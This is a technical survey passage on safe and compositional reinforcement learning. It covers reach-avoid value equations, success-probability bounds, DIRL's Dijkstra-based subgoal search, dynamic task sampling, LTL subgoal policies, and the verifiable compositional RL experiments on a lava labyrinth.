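The safety margin $h$ is $M$ in the unsafe region and $-M$ elsewhere, for some constant $M > 0$. The target margin $\ell$ is $-M$ in the target. Outside the target it can be any positive number, so it can increase with distance from the target to guide the agent there. Pan and colleagues prove that if $V(s)$ is negative, the policy succeeds from $s$ with probability at least $-V(s)/M$.

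Suppose $M = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, and the next step either reaches the target, with probability 0.9, or hits an obstacle, with probability 0.1. Then $V = 0.99 \times (-0.9 + 0.1) = -0.792$, so the theorem guarantees a success probability of at least 79.2%, while the true probability is 90%. The bound weakens quickly as the number of steps to the target grows. A policy that always succeeds after exactly 100 steps has $V = -0.99^{100} \approx -0.37$, so the theorem guarantees only about 37%.

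To correct for this, their algorithm also learns the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful runs, where $T$ is the arrival time, and divides the figure by it. In the 100-step example, this brings the figure back to 100%. Pan and colleagues do not present the corrected figure as a certified bound. With exact values, it would be a lower bound on the success probability, because $-V/M$ never exceeds the success probability times that average. But the algorithm estimates the average from sampled runs, and an estimate that is too low makes the policy look more reliable than it is.

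Training with the margins produced policies that reached the target much more often. Pan and colleagues compared their equation with one that assigns 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere, using the same amount of training and the same correction for time. On the hopping robot, the share of runs that reached the target rose from 32% to 94%, and on a simulated two-legged runner it rose from 44% to 80%. On two tasks without random noise, it rose from 45% to 78% for a point robot and from 47% to 88% for a fixed-wing aircraft. They had set $p$ to 0.5, so the policies trained with the margins did much better than required. With $p = 0$, the hopper learned to stay almost still, which minimizes the cost. Setting $p$ between 0.8 and 1 raised the cost sharply and increased success only slightly.

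Hoshino and Nakahira use more knowledge of the environment. In continuous time, the probability of success satisfies a partial differential equation that relates its change over time to its slope and curvature across the states. If the dynamics are known, training can penalise the network wherever its estimate violates this equation, including at states that no run has visited. They tested this on a one-dimensional problem with a known solution, using ten training runs per method. Training on the equation alone failed in six runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning found a good policy in all ten, but its probabilities were less accurate than in the four runs where the equation alone worked. Training first on sampled runs and then phasing in the equation also gave good policies in all ten, with probabilities about as accurate as in those four.

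### What remains true once a neural network learns the values

The convergence proofs for these equations rely on *contraction*, which means that applying the update to every state multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. This still holds when margins replace sums, because taking a maximum or minimum with a fixed number never widens the gap between two estimates. Hsu and colleagues use contraction to prove that Q-learning, which updates a table of values for state-action pairs from observed moves, converges for reach-avoid problems under much the same conditions as for ordinary ones, including that the agent keeps trying every pair.

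A neural network shares its weights across states, so changing them to correct one value also changes others, and the largest error can grow. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat their trained networks as "untrusted oracles". The network proposes an action, and a supervisor simulates the consequences with a model before allowing or rejecting it. Their claim of zero violations depends on this supervisor, which is a kind of shield (discussed in a later section).

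Pan and colleagues prove that their algorithm almost surely converges to a policy that is locally optimal for a stand-in objective based on the corrected probability. Such a policy can be much worse than the best one. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and value estimates that settle faster than the policy changes. Their experiments use neural networks on continuous states, where the estimates are not guaranteed to settle.

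The bound $-V/M$ holds for the exact solution of the equation, but a network only approximates that solution. Because of contraction, the network's value is off by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ if the two sides of the equation differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at *every* state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $M = 1$, a mismatch of 0.001 could mean an error of 0.1, or ten percentage points of success probability. A low training loss doesn't show that the mismatch is small at every state, because the loss averages over sampled states. A later section covers proof methods that check every state.

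Hoshino and Nakahira's theorem comes closest to a guarantee about the network itself. If the network nearly satisfies the differential equation and its boundary conditions on average over the whole domain, its estimate is close to the true success probability of the learned policy. The theorem assumes that the network is smooth enough and that noise acts on the system in every direction. It also contains a constant of unspecified size. This matters in practice because in the six failed runs of the one-dimensional test, the network's probabilities were badly wrong even though it violated the differential equation no more than in the successful runs.

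On the drifting car, the method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated probability from 0.0657 to 0.0586. Even the best network was therefore typically off by about 24 percentage points, the square root of 0.0586. It was still useful for seeing which states the car could recover from, but its estimates were too inaccurate to show that a subtask meets a 95% requirement. The theorem's noise assumption also seems not to hold for this car, because road friction is part of its state and stays constant during a run.

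Fontanari and colleagues tested their estimates by using them to switch between two policies. A fast policy controlled the hopping robot until the predicted chance of success fell below 99%, when a more careful policy took over. At the noise level used in training, the robot succeeded in 97.2% of runs with switching, compared with 90.8% for the fast policy alone. They suspect the success rate fell short of 99% because the fast policy led the robot into states that were rare in the training data.

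### Harmless and unsafe failures

Even a perfect estimate of the reach-avoid probability doesn't distinguish running out of time from hitting an obstacle. Suppose a cautious policy for the nine-room robot reaches the next room in 90% of runs and otherwise runs out of time without touching anything. A bold policy succeeds in 96% of runs and otherwise hits the block. Under the 0/1 reward, the bold policy scores higher, 0.96 to 0.90. Over a thousand runs, it would succeed about 60 more times than the cautious policy but cause about 40 collisions, while the cautious policy would cause none.

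The 0/1 reward gives 0 both for crashing and for failing safely. The equation of Pan and colleagues gives them different values, but the difference is too small to make the cautious policy score better here. Suppose the outcome is decided in one step, and that a cautious robot which fails is then stuck somewhere safe for ever. Success has a value of −1, a crash +1 and being stuck 0, so lower is better. Ignoring the discount, the cautious policy, which succeeds 90% of the time, scores −0.90. The bold policy, which succeeds 96% of the time and crashes 4% of the time, scores better, at $-0.96 + 0.04 = -0.92$. Adding a crash penalty of $\lambda$ to the 0/1 reward makes the cautious policy better only if $0.96 - 0.04\lambda < 0.90$, or $\lambda > 1.5$. The designer couldn't have known this threshold before training, because it depends on how often the available policies succeed and crash.

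A robot that runs out of time can often try again, but a collision may destroy it. If the cautious policy has the same 90% chance of success on a second attempt, its overall success rate is 99%, which is higher than the bold policy's, and it still causes no collisions.

Requiring a high success rate limits crashes only indirectly. If a policy reaches the target safely with probability at least $p$, at most a share $1-p$ of its runs can crash. Keeping collisions below 1% this way would require a success rate of 99%, which the cautious policy would miss even though it never crashes. The $p = 0.5$ that Pan and colleagues used would allow up to half of all runs to crash. Their reported success rates don't distinguish runs that crashed from runs that failed to arrive without crashing.

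It is more direct to set a second limit:

$$\text{maximise } \Pr(\text{reach the target safely}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{enter the unsafe region}) \le \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, the bold policy is not allowed on its own. If these two policies are the only ones, the best solution is a mixture of them. A robot that picks the bold policy at random in a quarter of its runs crashes in exactly 1% of all runs and succeeds in 91.5%. Someone who finds this unacceptable needs a smaller $\delta$ or a limit that applies from every state.

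Enforcing the limit requires an estimate of the crash probability. The learning rule of Fontanari and colleagues supplies one if the original labels are swapped, so that unsafe states get 1 and the target gets 0. They assume that every run ends in the target or the unsafe region, so the success and crash probabilities add up to 1. With a time limit, as in the formulation of Hoshino and Nakahira, a run can also end without reaching either region. The probability of this harmless failure is 1 minus the sum of the success and crash probabilities.

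Existing methods add the limit in different ways. Mestres and colleagues constrain the probability of leaving the safe set at any point in the run. Pan and colleagues compared against several algorithms that limit the expected discounted cost of unsafe states to zero. This limit allows no chance of a crash, and with random noise there may be no policy that moves and still meets it. Two of these algorithms, Sauté and CPPO, avoided unsafe regions well, but when they also had to limit a cost incurred at every step, they became so conservative that they seldom reached the target.

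Fontanari and colleagues describe SQRL, a 2020 method that trains a separate network to estimate each action's risk of failure and uses the estimate to constrain the policy, which learns the task from an ordinary reward. Over unlimited time, even a small risk per step makes eventual failure almost certain, so SQRL discounts future risk. As a result, its estimate is no longer the probability of failure that the safety limit refers to. The estimate also depends on the policy it constrains, and early in training it can be so pessimistic that the agent can't learn without corrections.

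## How does the agent choose a sequence of subgoals?

The abstract graph for the nine-room task has a path through each of the two corner rooms, but it doesn't show how the two differ in the actual building. DIRL, a 2021 algorithm by Jothimurugan and colleagues, discovers such differences by training the edge policies while it searches the graph. It uses each policy's success rate to decide where to search next.

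### From success rates to a shortest path

Suppose that the robot already has a policy for every edge. It completes a path if each subtask along it succeeds. The probability of this is the product of the edges' success probabilities, as long as each one is measured from the states in which the robot really begins that edge. DIRL turns the product into a sum by giving each edge the cost

$$c(e) = -\log P(e),$$

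where $P(e)$ is the success probability of the edge's policy. Success probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95 give costs of 0.105 and 0.051. The total is 0.157 after rounding, which corresponds to a success probability of $e^{-0.157} \approx 0.855$, the same as $0.90 \times 0.95$. The path with the lowest total cost is therefore the one with the highest product. (The next section explains why this product is a lower bound on the probability of completing the task.)

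Dijkstra's algorithm is the standard way to find the path with the smallest total weight through a network whose edge weights are never negative. That condition holds here because no probability exceeds 1. Beginning at the start vertex, the algorithm repeatedly takes the unprocessed vertex whose known path has the smallest total weight, fixes that path as final, and examines the edges that lead onwards.

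DIRL trains the policies for the edges leaving a vertex only when the search processes that vertex. If it trained a policy for every edge before searching, some of those edges might turn out to be irrelevant, and it wouldn't be clear which states in a region to start the training from.

### Training from where the robot arrives

By then DIRL already has policies for a complete path from the start to the vertex. It runs them in order many times, discards the runs that fail, and records the state in which each remaining run first enters the region. These states are samples from the *entry distribution*, which describes where in the region the agent is when it arrives. For a path $\rho$ whose last edge is $e$, the probability that the entry state lies in some set $S'$ is

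$$\Pr_{s \sim \eta_\rho}[s \in S'] = \Pr\big[s_i \in S' \,\big|\, \text{the run achieves } e\big],$$

where $i$ is the first step at which the run has safely reached the region, and the run itself starts from the entry distribution of the path without $e$. DIRL trains the next policies from this distribution.

A robot that comes to the top-left room from below enters the target region at its lower edge. DIRL trains the next policy from the distribution of these entry states, so the policies on the path it returns start from the same distribution in training and in use. If training started from states spread evenly over the region, most runs would begin where the robot never does, and the measured success rate would include those runs. Using the entry distribution requires a simulator that can restart from recorded states, an assumption discussed in a later section.

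### The search on the nine-room graph

The vertices $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ stand for the top-left, bottom-right and top-right rooms. The success rates below are invented for illustration. The block makes the first trip to the top-left room harder than the first trip to the bottom-right one. The policy from the bottom-right room almost never gets past the walls on the direct route.

| Vertex processed | Policies trained, with success rate | Cheapest known path costs afterwards |
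|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | to $u_1$: 0.90; to $u_2$: 0.98 | $u_1$: 0.105; $u_2$: 0.020 |
| $u_2$ | to $u_3$: 0.02 | $u_1$: 0.105; $u_3$: 3.93 |
| $u_1$ | to $u_3$: 0.95 | $u_3$: 0.157 |
| $u_3$ | none, because the task ends here | |

DIRL returns the path $u_0 \to u_1 \to u_3$, with an estimated success probability of 0.855. At run time, the robot uses the first policy until it reaches the top-left room and then switches to the second. It tracks which edge it is on, so it doesn't need to infer from its position whether it has already visited a corner.

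The search explored the wrong corner first, so the agent trained one useless policy. A robot that chose the easier first subtask would have gone to the bottom-right room and got stuck there.

In this run DIRL had to train all four policies, so delaying their training saved nothing. If there were an open door between the bottom-right and top-right rooms, and the policy for that trip succeeded with probability 0.97, the path through $u_2$ would have a cost of 0.051, less than the 0.105 for reaching $u_1$. DIRL would then process $u_3$ next and stop without training the policy from $u_1$ to $u_3$. Stopping there would be correct because a route whose first leg succeeds with probability 0.90 can't do better than 0.90 overall, and the route through $u_2$ already achieves 0.95.

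### Why the search can miss the best path

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the path with the lowest total weight if each edge has a fixed weight. In DIRL, an edge's weight depends on where the robot enters the edge's starting region, which depends on the path the robot took to get there.

Suppose a robot must reach $C$ through either $A$ or $B$, and then go on to $D$. It reaches $C$ with probability 0.95 through $A$ and 0.90 through $B$. But the route through $A$ leaves it beside a wall, where its probability of then reaching $D$ is only 0.5, compared with 0.95 if it arrives through $B$. The full route succeeds with probability $0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.475$ through $A$ and $0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855$ through $B$.

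DIRL returns the route through $A$. When it processes $C$, it compares 0.95 with 0.90 and keeps the higher. It then trains the policy from $C$ to $D$ only from the states beside the wall, so it never measures how well the robot would do from the other entrance. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge that edge costs aren't fixed in their setting and call the search order "an effective heuristic". There is no limit on how much success probability this heuristic can lose. If $D$ were unreachable from beside the wall, DIRL would find no working path, although one with a success probability of 0.855 exists.

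The reward for single edges adds to the problem because it is the same for every state in $C$. Training the policy from $A$ to $C$ therefore doesn't favor arriving away from the wall, even if that would be easy.

One remedy is to train a separate policy for each path by which the robot can reach an edge, but the number of paths grows quickly with the number of stages. The longest task in the sixteen-room experiments has four stages and 16 edges, and would need 60 policies. A task of the same form with ten stages would have 40 edges and need 4,092 policies.

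Splitting $C$ into two regions, one beside the wall and one clear of it, takes less work. The search then keeps a path to each and finds the better route. Smaller regions generally make an edge's cost depend less on how the agent entered the region, but they add edges to the graph, and someone has to know where to split. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) builds on the same abstract graphs and aims to refine SPECTRL formulas automatically.

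Even a perfect search would return only a single fixed sequence of regions, a limitation that Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that half of the runs that reach $C$ end up in its northern half and the rest in its southern half, and that the robot may finish at either $D$ or $E$. From the north it reaches $D$ with probability 0.99 and $E$ with probability 0.5, and from the south these probabilities are swapped. Either fixed sequence succeeds in 74.5% of these runs, while a robot that chose its destination after reaching $C$ would succeed in 99%.

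*A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a *meta-policy* that picks the next subtask after each one ends. The meta-policy receives only a coarse state, which groups all the states in which the same subtasks can start, and each subtask leads to exactly one coarse state. The meta-policy therefore can't distinguish north from south unless the designer defines different subtasks for the two halves.

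### What the 2021 experiments tested

Jothimurugan and colleagues built their tasks in the sixteen-room building from *segments*. In each segment, the robot goes to the diagonally opposite corner of a rectangle of rooms through either of the other two corners. The five tasks consist of half a segment, one segment, two, three and four, and their graphs have 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 edges respectively.

With all doors open, the competitors failed beyond the second task for different reasons. A method based on the temporal logic TLTL trains one policy without memory, so it can't record which rooms the robot has visited. The original SPECTRL learner has memory but treats the task as a single learning problem. Two methods based on reward machines use the structure of the task but don't plan over it. The comparison with R-AVI, an earlier method from the same group, is the most informative because R-AVI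 also plans over a graph and received the regions and graph that DIRL built. R-AVI retrains every edge policy several times from different starting distributions, while DIRL trains each at most once.

DIRL's training grows roughly linearly with the number of edges, partly because every edge policy gets the same number of practice runs. But a longer path also needs more reliable policies. To succeed 95% of the time, a robot needs a success rate of about 97.5% on each of two subtasks, but 99.4% on each of the eight subtasks in the four-segment task. If that extra reliability had required many more practice runs per edge, training would have grown faster than linearly. Apparently it didn't in this building, where moves have no randomness, but it could in a noisy environment.

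The choice of route matters little when the doors are open, so the experiments with obstructed routes are a better test of the search. In the nine rooms, most competitors did reasonably well when the robot only had to reach one corner. When it also had to continue to the top-right room, with walls closing the way from one of the corners, only DIRL and R-AVI learned the task. Only DIRL learned the version in which the block also counted as an obstacle. It also learned all five tasks in a sixteen-room building with many closed doors. None of these tests measures how often the search misses a better path, as it does in the example with the wall.

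Jothimurugan and colleagues also tested DIRL on Fetch, a simulated robot arm that brings a block to a goal. Its state has 25 numbers instead of two. The goal was fixed in one task and random in another, and DIRL learned both while the competing methods made little progress. Each of these tasks has only one path, so the results support dividing the task and training from entry distributions, but they aren't evidence for the search over paths. In a third task, the arm chose between two pairs of goal positions after lifting the block. DIRL took somewhat longer to learn this task than the first two and ended up about as successful.

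### Spending less training on poor routes

DIRL gives each edge a number of practice runs that the user fixes in advance. If the number is too low, a good route looks bad, and if it is too high, the agent wastes time on routes it will never use. Shukla and colleagues replaced the fixed number with *dynamic task sampling* in 2024. A program called the teacher repeatedly picks one of the subtasks that the agent can currently attempt, and the agent practises it briefly. The teacher then updates its score $Q$ for that subtask from the average return $g$ of the practice:

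$$Q \leftarrow \alpha g + (1-\alpha)Q.$$

The score is a running average that gives more weight to recent results when $\alpha$ is larger. The teacher usually picks the subtask with the highest score and occasionally picks one at random.

A subtask counts as learned when its success rate is above a chosen threshold and has stopped improving. The method then discards every other subtask that was useful only for reaching the same vertex. In the grid with two keys, once the agent can fetch the nearer key and open the door, it stops practising the route from the other key.

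| Method | Interactions with the environment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic task sampling, continuing from each reached subgoal | 2.45 million | 95% |
| Dynamic task sampling | 2.72 million | 96% |
| DIRL, moving on when a policy stops improving | 4.06 million | 95% |
| DIRL | 5.47 million | 94% |

Shukla and colleagues report these averages over ten trials for the two-key grid. Methods that used reward machines or learned from scratch stayed at 5% or below after 50 million interactions. In this table, dynamic task sampling needed half as many interactions as DIRL, although the paper describes the reduction as orders of magnitude. About half of the reduction comes from simply moving on when a policy stops improving. On a simulated arm that pushes two objects in a fixed order, dynamic task sampling needed half a million fewer interactions than DIRL modified to move on in this way.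 Discarding routes can't explain that difference, because the task has only one route.

In a search-and-rescue task, the agent could complete the steps in any order, so there were 24 possible paths. It reached an 87% success rate after 8.6 million interactions. Shukla and colleagues don't report a result for DIRL on this task.

Discarding routes early makes the problem with the wall worse. If the threshold is 90%, both ways into $C$ may qualify, and the method keeps whichever it learns first. If it keeps the route through $A$, the policy from $C$ to $D$ reaches only a 50% success rate and never counts as learned, but the method has already discarded the other route. DIRL would at least return a policy that works 47.5% of the time. Shukla and colleagues suggest practising the discarded subtasks less often instead of dropping them, which would let the method eventually find the best route.

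### Choosing subgoals at run time

Both methods train for one task in one environment, and a new formula can require new policies. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık et al., 2025) trains a single policy that takes the current subgoal as an input. Each subgoal consists of a condition to reach and a set of conditions to avoid. During training, the agent receives a new random subgoal whenever it completes one, and continues from its current state. It therefore practises from states in which earlier subgoals ended, but not from the distribution of starting states that any particular sequence would produce.

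The task arrives only after training, as an LTL formula. A program translates it into a Büchi automaton, a kind of automaton that can also judge endless runs, and lists the subgoals that would bring the agent closer to satisfying the formula. The agent then pursues the subgoal $\sigma$ with the highest value of

$$V_r(s,\sigma) - \lambda(s,\sigma)\,V_h(s,\sigma).$$

$V_r$ estimates the discounted reward for reaching the subgoal, so it is higher for subgoals that the agent can reach soon. $V_h$ estimates the worst safety violation on the way, and a positive value means that the agent is expected to enter a forbidden region. The agent also learns the weight $\lambda$, which determines how much the expected violation counts in each state.

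Guo and colleagues treat the avoid conditions as hard constraints in training, because one violation makes the formula permanently false, whatever reward the agent earns later. Some subgoals may be impossible, such as reaching the overlap of a blue and a green region in an environment where they don't overlap. If the agent hasn't reached its subgoal after somewhat longer than any subgoal took at the end of training, it switches to the next best. All the alternatives at that stage share the same avoid conditions, so a failed attempt that respected them doesn't rule out the next one. In a test with an impossible overlap close to the agent and a valid magenta region further away, the agent tried the overlap, timed out and went to the magenta region, while the competing methods got stuck. In a much larger environment, though, the agent might give up on regions it could have reached, because distant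 subgoals can also exceed the time limit.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on sixteen formulas that the agent had not seen in training, half in a grid of letters and half with a simulated robot that moves among coloured zones. The method succeeded in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the formula, and broke a safety condition in at most 2%. The strongest competitor overall was DeepLTL, by Jackermeier and Abate, whose policy sees the whole sequence of upcoming subgoals. DeepLTL succeeded in 71% to 97% of runs and broke a safety condition in up to 12%. With a four-legged robot, average success rates were 93% to 95% for Guo and colleagues' method and 0% to 9% for DeepLTL, although both methods used networks sized for the simpler robot.

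The constraints are hard only in the training objective, so the trained robot can still violate them. On endless patrols among the coloured zones, it entered a forbidden zone in 3% to 7% of runs, compared with 13% to 39% for DeepLTL. These runs were ten times as long as those in training.

An agent that chooses one subgoal at a time can miss a sequence that works. In the nine rooms, the trip to the bottom-right room is easier, so the agent would probably go there first. The only subgoal left would then be the top-right room, behind the walls. If the policy didn't find a long way round before the time limit, the method would report failure, although the route through the top-left room works. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their greedy choice. If the agent may start again in the same environment, they suggest trying the possible sequences one after another. DIRL avoids the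 problem because it trains the second leg before choosing the first.

Looking ahead also saved steps on the four simpler formulas for the coloured zones, where DeepLTL's successful runs took 220 steps on average, against 255 for the method of Guo and colleagues. On the four more complex formulas, DeepLTL averaged 505 steps and their method 409. Guo and colleagues attribute this to DeepLTL having trained only on shorter sequences than these formulas require.

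The more recent *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) returns to looking ahead by giving the policy a sequence of logical formulas taken from the task's automaton. The network uses attention, which learns how much weight to give each part of the input, so later subgoals can influence what the agent does now. The paper reports better performance than existing approaches in several environments. In the nine rooms, such a policy could learn to prefer the top-left corner because the top-right room comes next, but only if its observations show where the walls are.

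## How likely is the whole task to succeed, given the odds for each subtask?

In the nine-room illustration, DIRL multiplied success rates of 0.90 and 0.95 to get 0.855 for the whole task. Multiplying two probabilities normally requires independent events, and consecutive subtasks are rarely independent. For example, a robot that barely fits through a door may start the next subtask in an awkward position. The product is still a valid lower bound on the probability of success, as long as each rate describes the runs that reach its subtask.

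### Why the product is a lower bound

Let $e_0, \dots, e_{k-1}$ be the edges of the chosen path. Let $P_j$ be the probability that the policy for $e_j$ reaches the next region safely when it starts from the entry distribution that the earlier policies produce. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.2) that

$$\Pr[\text{the run satisfies the graph}] \ \ge\ P_0\, P_1 \cdots P_{k-1}.$$

The proof cuts each run *greedily*. A stretch ends at the first step at which the robot has safely reached the next region, which is also when the robot switches to the next policy. If $G_j$ is the event that the first $j$ stretches all succeed, the definition of conditional probability gives

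$$\Pr[G_k] = \Pr[G_1]\,\Pr[G_2 \mid G_1] \cdots \Pr[G_k \mid G_{k-1}].$$

In the runs in $G_j$, the robot's arrival states follow the entry distribution by definition. The outcome of the next subtask depends only on the arrival state and the next policy, because transitions in a Markov decision process depend only on the current state and action. So $\Pr[G_{j+1} \mid G_j] = P_j$, and $\Pr[G_k]$ equals the product of the $P_j$. Every run in $G_k$ satisfies the graph, so the probability of satisfying the graph is at least this product.

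This argument does not require the subtasks' outcomes to be independent. Suppose the floor is slippery in half of all runs and stays that way for the whole run. On a dry floor the robot always completes both subtasks, and on a slippery floor it completes each with probability 0.5. It therefore completes the first subtask in 75% of runs. Two thirds of those runs have a dry floor, so the robot goes on to complete the second subtask in about 83% of those runs. The product is 0.625, which equals the true success rate for the whole task ($0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25$). The state has to include the condition of the floor, because a tester who picked a new floor at random before each test of the second subtask would measure 75% instead of 83% and get a product of 0.56.

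The theorem is an inequality because some runs satisfy the graph without belonging to $G_k$. A robot heading for the top-left room might instead pass through the bottom-right room and still end up in the top-right one, completing the task by a path other than the planned one.

The greedy cut can also reject a run that another cut would accept. Suppose the robot must avoid water on the way to $A$, and must then avoid grass from $A$ to $B$. It reaches $A$, strays onto the grass, returns to $A$ and walks to $B$ without touching grass again. If the second stretch begins at the second visit to $A$, the run meets both requirements. The greedy cut begins the second stretch at the first visit, so that stretch includes the grass and the run fails.

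If the graph has only one path and the same safety rule applies everywhere, the two sides of the inequality are equal, because any run that can be split into successful subtasks can be split at the earliest possible visits to the subgoals. On other tasks the difference is probably small, since a robot rarely succeeds by a route it isn't trying to follow. The bound therefore leaves little room for errors in the subtask success rates.

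### When the tests start from the wrong states

DIRL measures each policy's success rate over the distribution of states in which the returned path enters that policy's subtask, so the rates apply to runs along that path. They no longer apply when someone reuses a policy after a different predecessor.

Suppose a region has two halves of equal size, $A$ and $B$, and the policy for the next subtask always succeeds from $A$ but succeeds 80% of the time from $B$. In tests that start evenly across the region, it succeeds 90% of the time. The policy before it completes its own subtask in 90% of runs, and when it succeeds, it always arrives in $B$. Multiplying the two success rates gives an estimate of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for the whole task, but the actual probability is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. More tests with evenly spread starts wouldn't reveal the error, because they would only confirm the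 90%.

The size of the error depends on how much the arrivals cluster. If no part of the region receives more than $k$ times the arrivals it would get if they were evenly spread, the failure rate is at most $k$ times the rate in evenly spread tests. Here $k$ is 2, and the failure rate rises from 10% to 20%. If the robot always came in through a doorway that covered a tenth of the region, $k$ would be 10, and a policy that failed 10% of the evenly spread tests could fail every time.

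Retraining a policy can cause the same problem. Suppose an old policy for the first subtask succeeds in 90% of runs and always arrives in $A$, so the whole task succeeds in 90% of runs. A new version completes the subtask in 95% of runs but arrives in $B$, which lowers the success rate for the whole task to 76%.

### Requiring success from every entry state

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by using the strict rule from the lava labyrinth, under which a policy meets its requirement only if it succeeds in time with probability at least $p$ from every permitted entry state.

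Their rule about where each policy may end makes the subtasks *composable*. In symbols, with $\mathcal{I}$ for a subtask's entry states and $\mathcal{F}$ for its exit states, every pair $i$ and $j$ must satisfy

$$\mathcal{F}_i \subseteq \mathcal{I}_j \quad \text{or} \quad \mathcal{F}_i \cap \mathcal{I}_j = \emptyset.$$

This condition rules out the case where a robot completes subtask $i$ and can start subtask $j$ from some exit states but not from others, so a planner can treat the whole exit set as one point.

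The planner works with a much smaller *high-level model*. Its states are the coarse states that a meta-policy sees, plus a goal and a failure state. Choosing a subtask leads to the next coarse state with probability $p$ and to the failure state with probability $1-p$. By Theorem 1, if every policy meets its requirement, the real system reaches the target under any plan with at least the probability of success that the plan has in the high-level model. For a fixed sequence of subtasks, the model's probability is again a product, this time of worst-case success rates.

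The proof goes through the plan one subtask at a time. When the robot starts a subtask, its state has some unknown distribution over the entry set. The robot's chance of completing the subtask is the average, over that distribution, of its chance from each state. Each of those chances is at least $p$, so the average is also at least $p$, whatever the distribution is.

The 2023 extended version of Neary and colleagues' paper proves the theorem for robots that observe only part of the state, for example through a camera. Each policy must then rely on the observations made since it took control. The robot also needs a signal that it has reached an exit state, and Neary and colleagues assume that this signal exists.

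For the region with halves $A$ and $B$, the worst-case rate is 0.80 and the forecast is 0.72, which is correct if the robot arrives in $B$. If it arrives in $A$, the true probability is 0.90, but the forecast is still 0.72. If the policy always fails from one corner of the region, its worst-case rate is 0 and the forecast is useless, even if the robot almost never goes there. The designer can remove the corner from the entry set, but composability then requires removing it from the exit sets of all preceding subtasks, and the policies for those subtasks have to learn not to finish there.

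*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) applies a similar approach to teams of agents. A contract lists the events that may start a subtask and gives a minimum probability of success for each. Any component that satisfies the contract can replace another without rechecking the whole task. In one example, a knight steps on a pressure plate to begin the team's mission, and the team can reuse the component for this step whether it then takes the upper or the lower path to the throne.

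### Turning one target into a target for each subtask

Theorem 1 also works in reverse. Given a target for the whole task, such as 0.95, a designer can look for subtask requirements that are sufficient to reach it. Neary and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem. The unknowns are the requirement $p_c$ for each subtask $c$ and the number of times $x(s,c)$ that the plan is expected to start subtask $c$ in high-level state $s$. The objective is to make the sum of the requirements as small as possible:

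$$\min \sum_c p_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{(s,c)\,\to\,\text{goal}} x(s,c)\,p_c \ \ge\ 0.95.$$

The sum in the constraint covers the subtasks that end at the goal. Further constraints keep the plan consistent by requiring that, in every state except the goal and the failure state, the expected number of starts equals the expected number of arrivals, plus one if the task begins there. Arrivals are also products of $x$ and $p$, so the problem is *bilinear* and harder to solve than a linear one. However, the high-level model is small enough for a commercial solver to find the best solution.

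For a route with two subtasks, the solution requires $\sqrt{0.95} \approx 0.975$ of each. Subtasks that the plan doesn't use have no requirement, so their $p_c$ is 0. The requirements add up to about 3.95 for a route with four subtasks and about 4.95 for a route with five. As a result, the first plan tends to have as few subtasks as possible. At this point the solver has no information about which subtasks are hard.

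To get that information, the algorithm picks the subtask whose measured success rate is furthest below its requirement, trains that subtask's policy for a while, measures the rate again and solves the problem again. A requirement cannot be set below the rate the policy has already achieved. Once a policy has used up its training allowance, its requirement cannot be set above its measured rate either. If no plan can then reach the target, the algorithm reports this and stops. The designer then has to accept a higher probability of failure, allow more training or divide the task differently.

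### The labyrinth experiment

Neary and colleagues tested the method on the lava labyrinth, with a target success probability of 0.95. The robot starts in the top-left corner, and the goal is in the bottom-left corner. In the grid version, the robot can turn left, turn right or move forward, and each action has a 10% chance of having the effect of a different one. Touching lava ends the run, so a robot that reaches an exit has avoided it.

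The shortest route goes straight down through rooms with lava and has four subtasks. After 600,000 training steps, two of them had a required success probability of about 1.0, presumably because their policies had already done that well in tests. The permitted failures were split between the other two, so each had a required success probability of 0.97 (0.975 before rounding). The policy for one of these, the upper lava room, stopped improving at 0.88 and reached its limit of 500,000 training steps.

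With a success rate of 0.88 in one room, the route could not reach 0.95 even if the robot never failed anywhere else. The solver switched to a longer route with five subtasks that avoids the lava rooms, and required a success rate of 0.99 on each ($0.99^5 \approx 0.951$). Training on these subtasks raised the success rate for the whole task above 0.95. The switch came after 800,000 of roughly 1.5 million training steps, so about half of the training went into the first route. The algorithm never trained policies for subtasks outside these two routes.

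A single policy for the whole labyrinth, trained with the same algorithm and network, took about 30 million steps to meet the target, while the divided system took fewer than 2 million. Neary and colleagues call this "not a fair comparison" because their method knew the entry and exit states in advance. The step counts also exclude the test runs. Thirty rounds of training with 300 test runs after each would add about 9,000 runs, but these are unlikely to account for a difference of more than 28 million steps.

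The random slips, to which Neary and colleagues attribute the stall at 0.88, may be only part of the explanation. When they repeated the experiment with image-based policies, the one for the same room reached 0.94. If the slips were equally frequent, a policy could have exceeded 0.88 there, and the algorithm abandoned a room that more or different training might have improved. The image-based robot also changed routes eventually. Its forecast for the short route was 0.91, four points below the target.

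In a third version, the agent had to push a ball through the labyrinth, with a physics engine computing the motion. The divided system met the target after 450,000 steps, while the single policy hadn't met it after more than 13 million. This comparison is unfair for the same reason.

The rates in these experiments were not worst-case rates. Neary and colleagues ran each policy 300 times from randomly chosen entry states and used the overall success rate. This is the same kind of test that gave 0.81 instead of 0.72 in the example with two halves. They acknowledge that it gives only a rough estimate of the worst-case rate, especially for the ball, which has infinitely many entry states per subtask. (Even with the right starting states, 300 runs leave some sampling error, a subject for a later section.)

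The forecasts still matched the measured success rates closely. One likely reason is that the entry sets were small. The ball had to be within half a metre of a fixed point and moving at no more than half a metre per second, so the policy's chance of success probably didn't vary much between entry states. Larger entry sets would make the preceding subtask easier but random tests less reliable.

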